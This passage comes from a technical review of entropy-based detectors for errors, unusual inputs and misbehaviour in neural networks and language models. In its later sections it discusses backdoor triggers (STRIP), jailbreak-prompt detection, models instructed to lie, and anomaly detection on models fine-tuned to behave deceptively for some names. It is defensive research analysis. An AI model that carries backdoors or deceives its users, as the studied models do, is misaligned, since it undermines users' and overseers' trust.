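Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often give wrong answers to questions whose answers they have learned. Most of these failures are weak evidence for that claim. In 73% to 85% of them, depending on the model, the first token matched the right answer and only the continuation was wrong, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". All of the probability on "Adam" might have come from "Adam Levine", in which case it doesn't show that the model had learned "Adam Smith".

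Grading may also explain part of the increase with size. The researchers counted an answer as wrong unless it contained an accepted form of the right one, so a correct answer in an unlisted form could be counted as a commitment failure. If the grader rejected 5% of correct answers, these would make up 0.6% of the recorded errors for a model that is right 10% of the time, but 7% for one that is right 60% of the time.

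The failures with a wrong first token are better evidence that the right answer was available, but they are not low-entropy errors. If the right answer's tokens have a total probability of at least 0.2 and some other token ranks first, the entropy is at least 0.50 nats. If ten answers are sampled at temperature 1, there is at least about an 89% chance that one or more will start with one of the right answer's tokens, so semantic entropy would often be above zero.

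In the assistant models, the average probability of the wrong first token did rise with size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. It stayed near 0.3 in the base models, which suggests that the rise comes from assistant training rather than size alone. The largest Qwen model also belongs to an older generation than the others, so the Qwen comparison doesn't isolate size.

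Wrong answers had the lowest entropy when they began with more of the same tokens as the right answer. In assistant models with at least 70 billion parameters, when only the first two tokens matched the right answer, entropy at the second token was only 0.05 to 0.10. These can be confident errors, but a matching start is little evidence that the model knew the right name.

### Refusals and citations

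Low entropy can also accompany a refusal to answer. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, gave four small assistant models 100 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, including questions about people and diseases that do not exist. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 across the four models, while no single feature of the text, such as length, exceeded 0.70.

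They point out that a refusal such as "I don't know" can have the same low entropy as a correct fact. Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the score. If the score is meant to detect false answers, it should not flag a refusal that is the right response to an unanswerable question. If it is meant to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, every low-entropy refusal counts against it. The score would then become less accurate as models learned to refuse when they should.

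For citations, the relationship reversed, and invented references had lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand suggest that a model can easily fill in the familiar pattern of a surname and a year, while a real reference requires specific details that are harder to predict. An alarm for high entropy would flag the real references and miss the invented ones. Mason and Anand therefore checked citations separately by looking up whether each source existed.

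### When errors are rare

A threshold that works well on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers can produce mostly false alarms in a deployed system that is rarely wrong. Suppose an alarm flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The table compares its results on such a test with its results on a system that gets only 2% of its answers wrong.

| | Test: 100 wrong, 100 right | In use: 200 wrong, 9,800 right |
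|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Right answers flagged | 10 | 980 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 89% | 14% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 18% | 0.5% |

Checking the flagged answers would still help, because only 0.5% of the rest would be wrong, compared with 2% of all answers. But people would have to check 1,140 answers to find 160 errors. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the share of right answers flagged would have to fall from 10% to 1.6%. The AUROC would be the same in both columns.

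The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the second column, the alarm makes 1,020 mistakes (40 missed errors and 980 false alarms), while flagging nothing would make only 200. The alarm is worth using only if a missed error does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. When Simhi and colleagues used the natural proportions of right and wrong answers instead of equal numbers, the best certainty threshold fell and more errors counted as certain.

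Harder questions cause the opposite problem. Small models got about 80% of the MedicalQA questions wrong. With that error rate and the same alarm, 47% of the unflagged answers would be wrong.

### Other languages and other question sets

The example assumes that the alarm flags the same shares of right and wrong answers everywhere, but these shares can also change. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested how well detectors transfer between English and Arabic. Its detector is a small neural network that uses changes in hidden states and attention between layers, along with token-probability statistics, so the results do not test entropy alone. The experiments used six models with TruthfulQA, in English and in Arabic translation, and HalluScore, an Arabic question set designed to test for hallucinations. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

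| Trained on | Tested on TruthfulQA, English | Tested on TruthfulQA, Arabic | Tested on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

On average, transfer between the two Arabic question sets worked better than transfer between languages, but results varied widely between models. On Arabic TruthfulQA, Phi-4-mini had an AUROC of 0.78 whether training was in Arabic or English, while Silma's AUROC fell from 0.79 with Arabic training to 0.43 with English training, which is worse than guessing.

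Alansari and colleagues also found that token probabilities were systematically lower and more spread out in Arabic than in English, which they attribute to the complexity of Arabic word forms. A token entropy threshold chosen for English would therefore tend to flag more Arabic answers, including correct ones. To compensate, they rescaled the features separately in each language, which requires a set of answers in the new language but no labels.

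HalluScore also shows how unbalanced tests can mislead. Phi-4-mini's detector had an F1 score of 0.978 on it but an AUROC of only 0.57. F1 combines the share of false answers that are caught with the share of flagged answers that are false. If 197 of the 206 test answers were false, a detector that flagged every answer would have the same F1 score.

### Answer length and automatic grading

Researchers usually grade answers automatically, and the grading method can make a detector look better than it is. One common method, ROUGE-L, scores an answer from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Studies often count an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and counts as wrong. Because ROUGE-L tends to reject long answers, any detector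 that responds to length can appear to detect errors.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L with grading by GPT-4o-mini, which judges meaning. Human annotators checked 200 answers, selected to include many on which the two methods disagreed, and confirmed 40% of the errors reported by ROUGE-L and 74% of those reported by GPT-4o-mini. The next table gives the AUROC of several detectors, averaged over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with GPT-4o-mini labels.

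| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.679 → 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |

ROUGE-L labels inflated all four scores for Mistral but only EigenScore for Llama. For both models, EigenScore beat semantic entropy with ROUGE-L labels but lost to it with GPT-4o-mini labels. The largest drop was in perplexity's score for Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score, but the drop is 31% of the original score.

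Even with the better labels, answer length predicted errors almost as well as semantic entropy did. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy computed from the same samples scored 0.77 and 0.73, and length-normalised entropy scored 0.76 and 0.66.

Wrong answers in these tests were longer, so length is a valid signal for a detector to use, but it might stop working if users asked for detailed answers. *The Illusion of Progress* also counts refusals as wrong, and a refusal is often longer than a name or date, which could partly explain why wrong answers were longer. Comparing right and wrong answers of similar length, with refusals in a separate category, would show how much entropy adds beyond length.

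### What semantic entropy was meant to detect

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, not confident errors, and it works fairly well for that purpose. In the tests by Phillips and colleagues, it had a higher average AUROC on all three question sets than any other single score, including the correctness probe, which needs labels.

Token entropy can also help people decide which answers to check. In Mason and Anand's experiment, 75.8% of replies were acceptable without checking. Checking the 10% of replies with the highest entropy, and replacing any fabrications with a refusal, raised this to 81.7%. Choosing the replies to check by length raised it to 79.2%, and choosing at random would have given about 78.2%. With 30% of replies checked, entropy gave 90.2% and length gave 87.6%, while random choice would have given about 83.1%. The gains would be smaller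 in a system with fewer errors.

This defence is reasonable as a description of the method, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a particular low-entropy answer. The user needs to know how often such answers are wrong, which depends on the model and the questions. Developers can estimate this rate by checking a random sample of low-entropy answers from their own system, but a small sample can miss rare errors. If they check 150 answers and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 2%.

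## Whether entropy finds unusual inputs and behaviour

Whether an input is unusual depends on the reference set of ordinary inputs and on how distance from that set is measured. A photograph of a snowy street is unusual among pictures of Cairo but not among pictures of Oslo. A picture of a street at night is far from daytime street pictures if distance is measured by brightness, but close to them if it is measured by content.

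Output entropy depends only on how the model divides its probability among the possible answers to one input, so it doesn't use a reference set or a distance.

Suppose a classifier uses a single number, x, to assign inputs to one of two equally common groups. Values in groups A and B follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, each with a variance of 0.5. The best possible classifier gives group B a logit 4x higher than group A's. The table compares its output entropy with the surprise of the input, which is −ln of the density of x across both groups.

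| x | Output entropy (nats) | Surprise of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 82.3 |

An input of 0 is almost as common as an input of 1, but an alarm for high entropy would flag it because it lies halfway between the groups, where entropy is at its maximum. The alarm would miss an input of 10, which is nearly 13 standard deviations from the closer centre, because the classifier is practically certain that it belongs to group B. The softmax only compares the groups with each other, and 10 is far more probable under B than under A.

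### Strange inputs with confident answers

Möller and de Boissière (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for classification tasks in the Rubin big data era*, tested whether entropy rises on strange inputs to SuperNNova. This network uses an exploding star's light curve, a record of its brightness over time, to decide whether it is a type Ia supernova. They tested an ordinary version and two Bayesian versions, which average 50 predictions from randomly varied copies of the network. They gave each version reversed light curves, shuffled light curves, and random brightness values. The table shows how much the average entropy changed from its level on normal supernovae.

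| Version | Reversed | Shuffled | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Bayesian, dropout | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Bayesian, learned spread of weights | +0.08 | +0.06 | −0.02 |

Entropy rose for the reversed and shuffled curves, especially in the Bayesian networks. It fell slightly for random values in all three networks, so on average they were slightly more confident about random numbers than about normal supernovae, about 98% of which they classified correctly. Möller and de Boissière suggest that random values may resemble faint, noisy supernovae.

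The Bayesian versions became less confident on real light curves from a different telescope. The average probability fell from 0.9 to 0.6, which for two classes raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.67 nats. However, these curves contained only early observations of each star, while the comparison curves were more complete, so missing data could explain part of the change.

Noise can also turn a correct answer into a confident error. In *Detecting unusual input to neural networks* (Martin and Elster, 2020), a network correctly labelled a photograph as "sea". After the researchers added random noise to the photograph, the network labelled it "forest" with a probability of 97.9%. With six possible labels, the entropy of that prediction is at most 0.14 nats.

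Martin and Elster also inverted the green channel of the test images, which cut accuracy from about 80% to 30%. Entropy distinguished the altered images from the originals with an AUROC of only 0.63. A score from five separately trained networks reached 0.76, as did Martin and Elster's own score, which uses Fisher information. This score measures how much the prediction would change if the network's weights moved slightly in the direction that makes the prediction more certain. The change should be small for inputs like those the network learned from.

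But this score can also miss unusual inputs. With enough noise added to a picture of a street, the network's top probability came close to 1, and every score fell towards zero.

### Density of hidden activations

Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, measure directly how far an input lies from the training data. Their method works on a network that has already finished training:

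1. Record one layer's activations on the training data and compress them to fewer dimensions.
2. For each class that the network predicts, fit a mixture of bell curves to the activations.
3. For a new input with activations z, compute the surprise −ln p(z), using all the classes' mixtures together.

They measure epistemic uncertainty with this surprise and aleatoric uncertainty with the entropy of the class probabilities given z, which they calculate from the same densities. The two columns in the example with groups A and B are a one-dimensional version of this split.

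The table shows how well surprise separated unusual images from ordinary test images in ResNet18, an image classifier. The last column gives the AUROC for disagreement among ten separately trained networks.

| Training images | Unusual images | Layer 1 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| House numbers | House numbers turned 90° | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
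| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 turned 90° | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | White noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.04 means that house numbers almost always scored as *less* surprising than the CIFAR-10 photographs the network was trained on. Postels and colleagues connect this to a known weakness of density models, which is that in many dimensions the point of highest density can be unlike any real example. For example, if a vector has 1,000 independent entries, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, a typical sample has a surprise of about 1,419 nats. The vector of all zeros has a surprise of only 919 nats, although a sample would practically never come close to it. Plain, low-contrast images such as house numbers may similarly lie in a high-density region where varied photographs rarely fall.

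The deep layers avoid this failure but have another, called feature collapse. A classifier learns to ignore features that don't help it choose a class, so a strange input can produce the same activations as an ordinary one. If a network that distinguishes cats from dogs discards colour, a green cat will look normal in the last layers. This could explain why white noise was easy to detect in early layers but hard in layer 34.

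Whether missing the green cat is a fault depends on what the detector is for. Postels and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should rise only for unusual inputs that the model handles badly, so a good detector of unusual inputs is not necessarily a good measure of epistemic uncertainty. When they gradually rotated images or blurred them with noise, surprise in the early layers rose after slight changes. Surprise in the deep layers followed the loss of accuracy more closely, much as disagreement between several networks does.

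Training networks to also preserve enough information to reconstruct the input made unusual images easier to detect but hardly affected accuracy. Two networks can therefore be similarly accurate but differ greatly in how well they detect unusual images. The experiments did not include a single network's output entropy as a detector of unusual images, so they don't show how much density improves on it.

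### Backdoored classifiers and abnormally low entropy

A backdoor trigger can make entropy too low instead of too high. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, detect triggers in images by disturbing each image and checking whether the prediction becomes uncertain:

1. Blend the incoming image with each of N clean images, usually 100.
2. Compute the entropy of the prediction for each blend, and average the results.
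3. Flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

In their example, the network's predictions vary when a handwritten 8 is blended with other digits. If the 8 has a small square in the corner, which is the attacker's trigger, the network predicts 7 for every blend because the trigger overrides everything else in the picture.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. They fit a normal distribution to the images' average entropies and choose the value that would flag, for example, 1% of them. The table gives results at that setting, with entropies in bits. Each row covers 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images.

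| Images | Trigger | Mean entropy, clean images | Threshold | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| Handwritten digits | Heart | 0.189 | 0.024 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

(According to the paper's text, fewer than 1% of triggered images escape at this setting in every case, but the first row contradicts this.) Triggered and clean images were far apart in entropy on CIFAR-10. With the small trigger, the highest entropy of any triggered image was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit, while the lowest for any clean image was 0.029 bits.

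STRIP works because it adds a reference set and a distance, which plain output entropy lacks. The reference set is the clean images, and the distance is how far an image's average entropy falls below theirs. Without blending, low entropy would be of little use, because a good classifier is also nearly certain about most clean images.

Gao and colleagues reason that predictions for a clean image vary from blend to blend, but their formula averages the entropies of the separate predictions, which does not directly measure that variation. If the model assigns all its probability to 3 for one blend and to 5 for another, the average entropy is 0, as it would be for a triggered image. The entropy of the average prediction would be 1 bit. The method works in these tests because blending a clean image usually makes each prediction uncertain, as well as different from the others.

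A trigger that works only on some classes is harder to detect. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 backdoor that made a model label images from seven classes as "horse" 98% of the time but worked much less often on ships and trucks. Triggered and clean images still had visibly different entropy distributions, but choosing a good threshold required examples with the trigger, which a defender would not normally have. Gao and colleagues therefore consider STRIP unreliable against this attack.

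### The trend of entropy over a prompt

In language models, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for signs of jailbreak prompts in how entropy changes from token to token. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b on each prompt, applied the logit lens at eight layers, and recorded the entropy at every position. They then summarised each sequence of entropies as a single number, in several ways:

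- The mean is the average entropy over the prompt.
- Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions. It is the share of pairs in which the later position has higher entropy, minus the share in which it has lower entropy.
- Monotonicity is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

For entropies of 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, the mean is 4.1. One of the six pairs rises and five fall, so τ is −0.67. If harmful prompts typically have falling entropy, monotonicity is 0.67, because two of the three steps go down.

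The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The harmless ones came from UltraChat, which contains everyday requests to an assistant, and from the benign part of WildJailbreak. Matching each harmful collection with each harmless one gives six pairs. As a control, Nikolenko and colleagues also used benign prompts from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful ones in subject and wording, such as a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The table gives AUROCs at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

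| Score and prompts | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy, UltraChat against AdvBench | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Monotonicity, UltraChat against AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Monotonicity, average of six pairs | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Kendall's τ, average of six pairs | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Monotonicity, average with JailbreakBench benign prompts | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Harmful prompts had a stronger downward trend in Llama and Qwen but a stronger upward trend in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues describe the method as training-free, but they had to estimate the trend's direction for each model from held-out prompts. Using Llama's direction for Gemma would reduce Gemma's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.24.

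They conclude that the trend carries most of the signal and that averages carry little. This holds for Llama at the layer in the table, but the paper's appendix reports that mean entropy at the last layer scored 0.91 for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen across the six pairs, close to the best trend scores. (No score in those appendix tables is below 0.5, so they may count separation in either direction, which would make them somewhat generous.)

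Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop in the control to overlap between the benign and harmful prompts. Complete overlap would give an AUROC of 0.5, but against StrongREJECT it was 0.09 for Llama and 0.12 for Qwen. In about nine out of ten pairs, the harmless prompt showed the supposedly harmful trend more strongly than the harmful prompt. The score separated the two collections well but in the wrong direction, so it must reflect some difference between them other than harmful intent.

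Prompt length is an obvious candidate. Suppose entropy falls steadily over the first ten tokens, as the model gets more context, and then fluctuates randomly around a lower level. Kendall's τ would be about −0.76 for a 20-token prompt and −0.19 for a 100-token prompt, although entropy follows the same pattern in both. Short prompts would appear to have a stronger downward trend than long ones, regardless of their content. If the StrongREJECT prompts are longer than the benign JailbreakBench ones, length could explain the reversed scores.

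Two details in the appendix make prompt length a more plausible explanation. The highest entropy in the prompt, measured at the first layer, scored 0.93 for Llama. The first layer is unlikely to represent a harmful purpose, but the maximum of a sequence tends to rise with the number of tokens. The appendix also defines monotonicity differently, as the upward changes in entropy divided by all the changes. For the same overall fall in entropy, this ratio moves closer to 0.5 as the prompt gets longer.

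Nikolenko and colleagues did not test whether length or perplexity could explain their results instead, and they list both among the baselines for future work. Perplexity matters because oddly worded prompts could change the entropy trend whether or not they are harmful.

The study also did not check whether any prompt produced a harmful answer. It used versions of Llama and Gemma without assistant training, which had little refusal behaviour for a jailbreak to overcome. The results therefore concern recognising harmful-looking requests, and do not show whether entropy changes when an attack works.

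### Models told to lie

Researchers would also like to detect deception from inside a model. In *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024) drew on research suggesting that lying takes people more mental effort than telling the truth. They instructed language models to lie or to tell the truth, and used the logit lens and the tuned lens to decode the predictions at each layer. Entropy was higher when the models constructed lies. When the models told the truth, their predictions approached the final output in earlier layers. In their own summary, *An information theoretic study of lying in LLMs*, the researchers describe the differences as large.

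The difference could come from the number of possible answers rather than from deception, since a question may have one true answer and many false ones. When asked for the capital of France, a truthful model might give "Paris" nearly all the probability, while a lying model could choose among dozens of other cities. If it split its probability evenly among ten, the entropy would be 2.30 nats. Asking a model to name a city that isn't the capital of France would have the same effect without requiring it to lie, so this would make a good control. Questions with only two possible answers would leave a lying model just one false answer to choose.

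It is also unclear whether findings about models told to lie apply to other kinds of deception. The instruction to lie is part of the prompt, and entropy profiles vary with the task a prompt sets. When a model misleads its user to reach some goal other than doing what the user asked, its prompt contains no such instruction, and its computation may differ.

There is some evidence that different kinds of lies have features in common. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, count an answer as a lie if it is wrong and the model "knows" the right one, though some other definitions also require an intention to deceive. After a suspected lie, they ask the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and run a classifier on its replies. They trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5 with instructions to lie, but it also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie,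 on sycophantic lies that agree with the user, and on lies that arose when a model acted as a salesperson.

This makes it more reasonable to study lies told on instruction, but it concerns how models answer questions after a lie, not their entropy while lying. Entropy results may transfer less well to other lies. Training a model to repeat one particular falsehood should raise that answer's probability and lower its entropy, so the lie could have entropy as low as a confident truth. An honest guess can also have high entropy. A detector would have to distinguish lies from both confident truths and honest guesses, and comparing instructed lies with instructed truths tests neither distinction.

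### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags cases where a model's internal activity differs from its activity on a reference set of trusted examples. It makes no assumption about what form misbehaviour will take. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* on models they had trained to behave in two ways.

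They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that mention a person's name. The models learned to answer correctly when the name came from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it came from the other, such as Bob. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained difficult questions with other names from both groups, and the detector had to pick out the Bob-like cases. An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Adding more names made most of the tasks harder.

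Their simplest detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average trusted activation after rescaling each direction by how much the trusted examples vary along it. The squared distance is Σ zᵢ², where the zᵢ are the rescaled coordinates. Another detector, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated an example is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are.

The quantum entropy score also uses the unlabelled test cases. It looks for directions in which these cases vary more than the trusted ones, because a group of anomalies may have shifted together in one direction. In its usual form, up to the scaling of the constant α, the score is

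s = Σ wᵢ zᵢ², with wᵢ = exp(αλᵢ) / Σ exp(αλⱼ)

λᵢ is the variance of the test cases along direction i, relative to that of the trusted cases. At α = 0, all directions count equally, so the score ranks the cases exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. As α grows, the score depends more on the direction with the greatest excess variance. Suppose λ is 5 in one direction and 1 in another, and two cases lie at (3, 0) and (0, 3). Their Mahalanobis distances are both 3, but with α = 1 their scores are 8.84 and 0.16.

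The score gets its name from how the method chooses the weights, which maximise α Σ wᵢλᵢ plus the entropy of the weights. The score itself is not the entropy of any prediction or activation. The entropy term corresponds to the von Neumann entropy of the matrix that holds the weights, and it keeps the score from relying on a single direction.

The table gives AUROCs after combining the layers. "Attribution" means that, instead of the activations themselves, the detector used estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer.

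| Model and task | Quantum entropy | Local outlier factor | Local outlier factor, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Mistral, city populations | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Mistral, sentiment | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Mistral, language inference | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Llama, addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Llama, city populations | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Llama, sentiment | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
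| Llama, language inference | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The language-inference task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Quantum entropy scored 0.81 for Mistral on this task, well above the local outlier factor on the same activations, but the attribution version did better still without seeing the test cases in advance. Its score of 0.57 for Llama is hard to count as a failure, because Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on the test questions, so there was little unusual behaviour to find. Llama did learn the difference on city populations, but every detector in the table was still close to chance there.

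Averaged over all tasks, quantum entropy scored 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for the Mahalanobis distance. The comparison is uneven because quantum entropy had access to the test cases. It is suitable for reviewing a batch of past behaviour, but not for stopping the first anomaly as it happens. Excess variance can also have harmless causes. The test questions here were harder than the trusted ones, and on city populations the correct answers had changed from almost always "true" to almost always "false".

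The detectors worked about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. For quantum entropy on Llama, the average AUROC was 0.81 on questions where the answer was the same for both kinds of names and 0.77 where it differed. An anomaly detector can therefore correctly flag an unusual computation even when the model's answer is right.

Johnston and colleagues did not test output entropy, but one of their scores measured uncertainty by how much the model's reply shifted after they suggested an answer and repeated the question. On Mistral, this score had an average AUROC of 0.51 for detecting the Bob-like cases, while the distances computed from activations scored 0.82 and 0.85.
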